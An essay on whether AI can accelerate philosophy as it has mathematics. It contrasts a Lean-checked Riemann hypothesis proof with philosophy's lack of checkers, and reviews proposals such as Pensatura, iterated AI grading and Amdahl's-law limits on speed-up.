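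### What mathematics has that philosophy lacks

AI has already sped up mathematics, a subject that people do mainly by thinking. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as better than any human at solving open problems. Within a few months, these systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of such problems.

The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's users certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

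1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. The code runs without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
3. The code proves that exact statement, and not a similar one. Two separate programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several independent checkers agreed, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one.

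In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Developers can use a checker like this to train a system, by having it attempt thousands of problems and training it on the attempts that pass. People can then rely on a result that passes without trusting the system or understanding what it did. Even mathematicians often have to work without such a checker. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

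Philosophers can use Lean too, but it settles much less for them. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, as another program did for a version of Gödel's argument for God. It can't confirm that a formal sentence captures what people mean by "conscious" or "wrong", and no expert committee has vetted a standard translation. It also can't check whether the premises are true. Someone might argue that only living things can be conscious, and that AI systems are not alive and therefore aren't conscious. Lean would certify both this argument and one for the opposite conclusion that starts from the premise that anything that processes information in the right way is conscious.

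The verification problem is the difficulty of training or trusting an AI system on questions whose answers nobody can check. It is least serious for results like the impossibility theorems of population ethics, which show only that certain conditions conflict. An AI system could search for more of these theorems, and a computer could check the proofs. People would still have to judge whether the conditions were plausible enough for the conflict to matter, and decide which condition to give up.

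### Technology ahead of philosophy

The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that AI will speed up science and technology more than philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares future AI philosophy with the pictures that image generators made at the time. Many were impressive except for the hands, which had four or six fingers or two thumbs. An AI system might likewise be brilliant at engineering and bad at ethics.

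Developers have since largely fixed the hands, but that may not answer him, because anyone can count fingers and so the developers could tell when they had succeeded. A subtle mistake in a theory of moral status could remain through every round of improvement because nobody recognized it as a mistake. Companies also have a much stronger financial reason to automate programming than to automate ethics.

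This kind of imbalance could leave people worse prepared even if AI helped philosophers a great deal. Suppose a dangerous technology is thirty years away at the present pace. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast and philosophy twice as fast, the technology will arrive in three years, and philosophers will have done six years' worth of work by then, instead of the thirty they would have done without AI.

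Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about the relative speeds. He argues that philosophers seldom need physical experiments, which may slow much of science. He also points out that evolution never selected people for philosophical ability, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and very capable AI systems might do the same. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI fell short, he thinks it would probably get closer to them than humans would. But experiments also catch scientists' errors, so doing without them is an advantage only if philosophers have some other way to tell when they are moving quickly in the wrong direction.

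### Buying more thought

Strohmaier expects philosophy to become a capital-intensive subject, in which much of the research depends on paying for computing power. He thinks philosophy suits this approach because its questions are interconnected. An answer in metaphysics may depend on issues in the theory of meaning, the theory of knowledge and physics, and few people can follow all of them. AI systems could find the relevant claims in each field, write published theories in formal notation, and search for counterexamples on a scale no human team could match.

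He sees the most promise in areas that are already fairly formal, such as decision theory. Elsewhere, he thinks AI could at least work out which combinations of views remain coherent under examination. That would help someone choose a position, but many incompatible combinations may be equally coherent, and more computing would then only find more of them.

Someone also has to identify the good counterexamples among those an AI system generates. Suppose a system produces 10,000 possible counterexamples to a definition of knowledge, of which ten are good, and a second system passes 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Philosophers would then receive 9 good counterexamples mixed with about 500 bad ones. If the first system produced ten times as many candidates of the same quality, philosophers would have ten times as much to read. At that point, better judging would help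 more than generating more candidates, but the best models tested in 2025 still made many mistakes in ranking philosophical critiques.

Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to build something close to what Strohmaier describes. In an earlier paper, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros argued that AI tools could do as much for philosophy as writing did. These tools would help human philosophers find relevant work, notice errors and trace the consequences of a view. They inferred that philosophers with such tools would be more likely to reach true beliefs. That step is uncertain because the tools would help every side. If a physicalist could find the flaw in an argument about zombies in a minute, an opponent could repair the argument just as fast.

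Their new system, Pensatura, is meant to do the philosophy itself, quickly enough to inform practical decisions. It splits the work on a question into many AI tasks, in which it looks up sources, develops arguments, examines objections and assembles an answer. It records every argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and later inquiries can challenge that claim or build on it. Lean checks the arguments that the system has put into symbols. Clay says that the prototype already uses about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly the length of 15,000 books. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

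A shared record could remedy philosophers' reluctance to use one another's results, but it could also spread mistakes. If an answer depends on ten recorded claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. A system should report this figure, and Clay says that Pensatura includes a way of estimating probabilities. But the calculation requires a probability for each claim, and for claims about consciousness or duty there is no record of past successes from which to calculate one.

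### Choosing an AI to trust

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways of getting trustworthy philosophy from AI without a checker. One relies on people often being able to recognize better work than they can produce. Many philosophers can tell that Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would train the systems to earn higher grades. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

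The first round seems feasible, since a small group of human raters nearly agreed about critiques of arguments after several hours of discussion. Later rounds are riskier because each generation inherits the tastes of its graders. If philosophers slightly overrate confident writing, the systems they reward will write more confidently, and may also overrate confidence when they grade the next generation. After ten generations, people might not be able to tell whether high grades still reflected insight. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that grading may never lead to a single answer, since the best possible Kantian might reason just as well as the best possible utilitarian.

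He suggests running the process with several different models and trusting the conclusions they agree on. Agreement is good evidence only if the models don't make the same mistakes, and models trained on much the same text already tend to agree on questions that divide philosophers. Researchers could learn more by trying the method in mathematics. They could start with graders who know only school mathematics, hide the correct answers, and see whether the tenth generation finds them. If the method failed there, it would be hard to trust in ethics.

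Bentham's Bulldog considers a proposal by Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. People would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer the unanswered philosophical questions.

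However, success on checkable questions may not favor one approach over the others. Two systems could forecast elections equally well even if one accepts the repugnant conclusion because a simple principle implies it, and the other rejects the principle because the conclusion seems absurd. We could not tell from their forecasting records which is right. Skill at checkable questions also may not transfer to philosophy. Training models to reason at length about checkable problems has greatly improved their mathematics but made little difference to how well they judge philosophical arguments.

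Questions that once belonged to philosophy might make a better test. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* lists several, including whether matter consists of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Developers could give each system only texts from before scientists answered these questions and see which way of reasoning came closest to the truth. But this test can use only questions that turned out to be checkable, and the questions that remain in philosophy may be different in kind.

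All these plans might end with an AI system giving a surprising answer for reasons that people can't follow. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, questions whether developers should build AI that people will believe because it sounds profound, when nobody can trace how it reached its conclusions. Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has read if proof-checking software has verified it. People would have no such software for an obscure argument about moral status, and they couldn't rely on their own understanding either. Developers could require arguments that people can follow, but this would limit AI to philosophy that people can understand.

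### Doubts about the whole enterprise

Schwitzgebel discounts philosophy written by AI because it lacks the evidence of quality that an expert's authorship provides. According to Daily Nous, he thinks experts actively choose each word when they write a paper, and that those choices reflect knowledge they may not be aware of having. An expert who only approves an AI draft may be agreeing passively. He does not want philosophers to reject every use of AI in writing, but he thinks journals should reject papers written by AI.

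Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it may hardly matter who wrote the paper. Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would stop being worth reading if AI had found it. AI has since found one, and mathematicians took it seriously at once because the computer checks made the author's reputation irrelevant. Schwitzgebel's reason therefore applies most strongly to arguments that only a reader can assess, which includes most of philosophy. It also depends on how good AI is. If experts regularly preferred essays by AI without knowing who wrote them, AI authorship would become a reason to read something.

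Daniel Kaufman raises a more basic objection in his post on Leiter Reports. He says that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and will never produce a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science, because it expresses a particular person's outlook and develops through conversation with others. On this view, a machine that supplies answers would not serve philosophy's purpose. Justin Weinberg has similar doubts about the idea of philosophy behind Pensatura, although he finds Clay's experiment interesting.

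Some people object to the new mathematics on related grounds. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand. If they are right, even a perfect checker would not give mathematicians everything they want.

Kaufman's critics reply that philosophers do accumulate something. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero lists knowledge of which arguments fail, which versions of a theory an argument refutes, and what each theory still has to explain. Much of this work is matching theories with objections, which AI could do on a huge scale. Kaufman may still be right about why philosophy is worth doing. But a company that has to decide how to treat a possibly conscious system needs a defensible answer whatever philosophy is for, and his view doesn't provide another way to get one.

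### Steps that more computing cannot shorten

Even excellent AI philosophers could not speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose a fraction *s* of a project has to happen one step after another at its present speed, while *N* workers can share the rest. Then

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *s* is 0.3 and *N* is 100, the speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.3. In a project that would have taken ten years, the hundred workers finish the shared seven years of work in less than a month, but the rest still takes three years. A million workers would hardly be faster. Halving *s* to 0.15 would raise the speed-up with a hundred workers to about 6.3.

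The formula describes the effect of running more copies of a worker, but AI systems may also think faster than people, so a long chain of reasoning need not be slow. Steps that depend on the pace of human beings, or on evidence that takes time to collect, would still be slow.

Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for months, for example, and other people checked it in a day, but explaining it is taking much longer. Rubinstein's draft guide already runs to 265 pages, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. In *Mathematics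 in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao finds that current AI has a mixed record at explaining proofs, though he expects it to improve considerably.

Finding arguments is probably the easiest step in philosophy to speed up, since AI can already write many objections and counterexamples. Checking an argument is harder to separate from accepting it than in mathematics. Once a computer has confirmed that an argument is valid, the main remaining test is whether able people still accept its premises after thinking about them, and there is a limit to how fast people can think. Public acceptance may take even longer. More than a century passed between early arguments against slavery and its abolition in British colonies.

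How much this matters depends on who has to be convinced. A company could change how it treats its AI systems once a few dozen people had accepted an argument, and AI might help them examine it in weeks. A law protecting those systems would need support from many more people, most of whom would never study the argument. AI could speed that up too, by tailoring explanations to each person and answering their objections. But unless people first get better at checking philosophy, faster persuasion would spread bad arguments as quickly as good ones.
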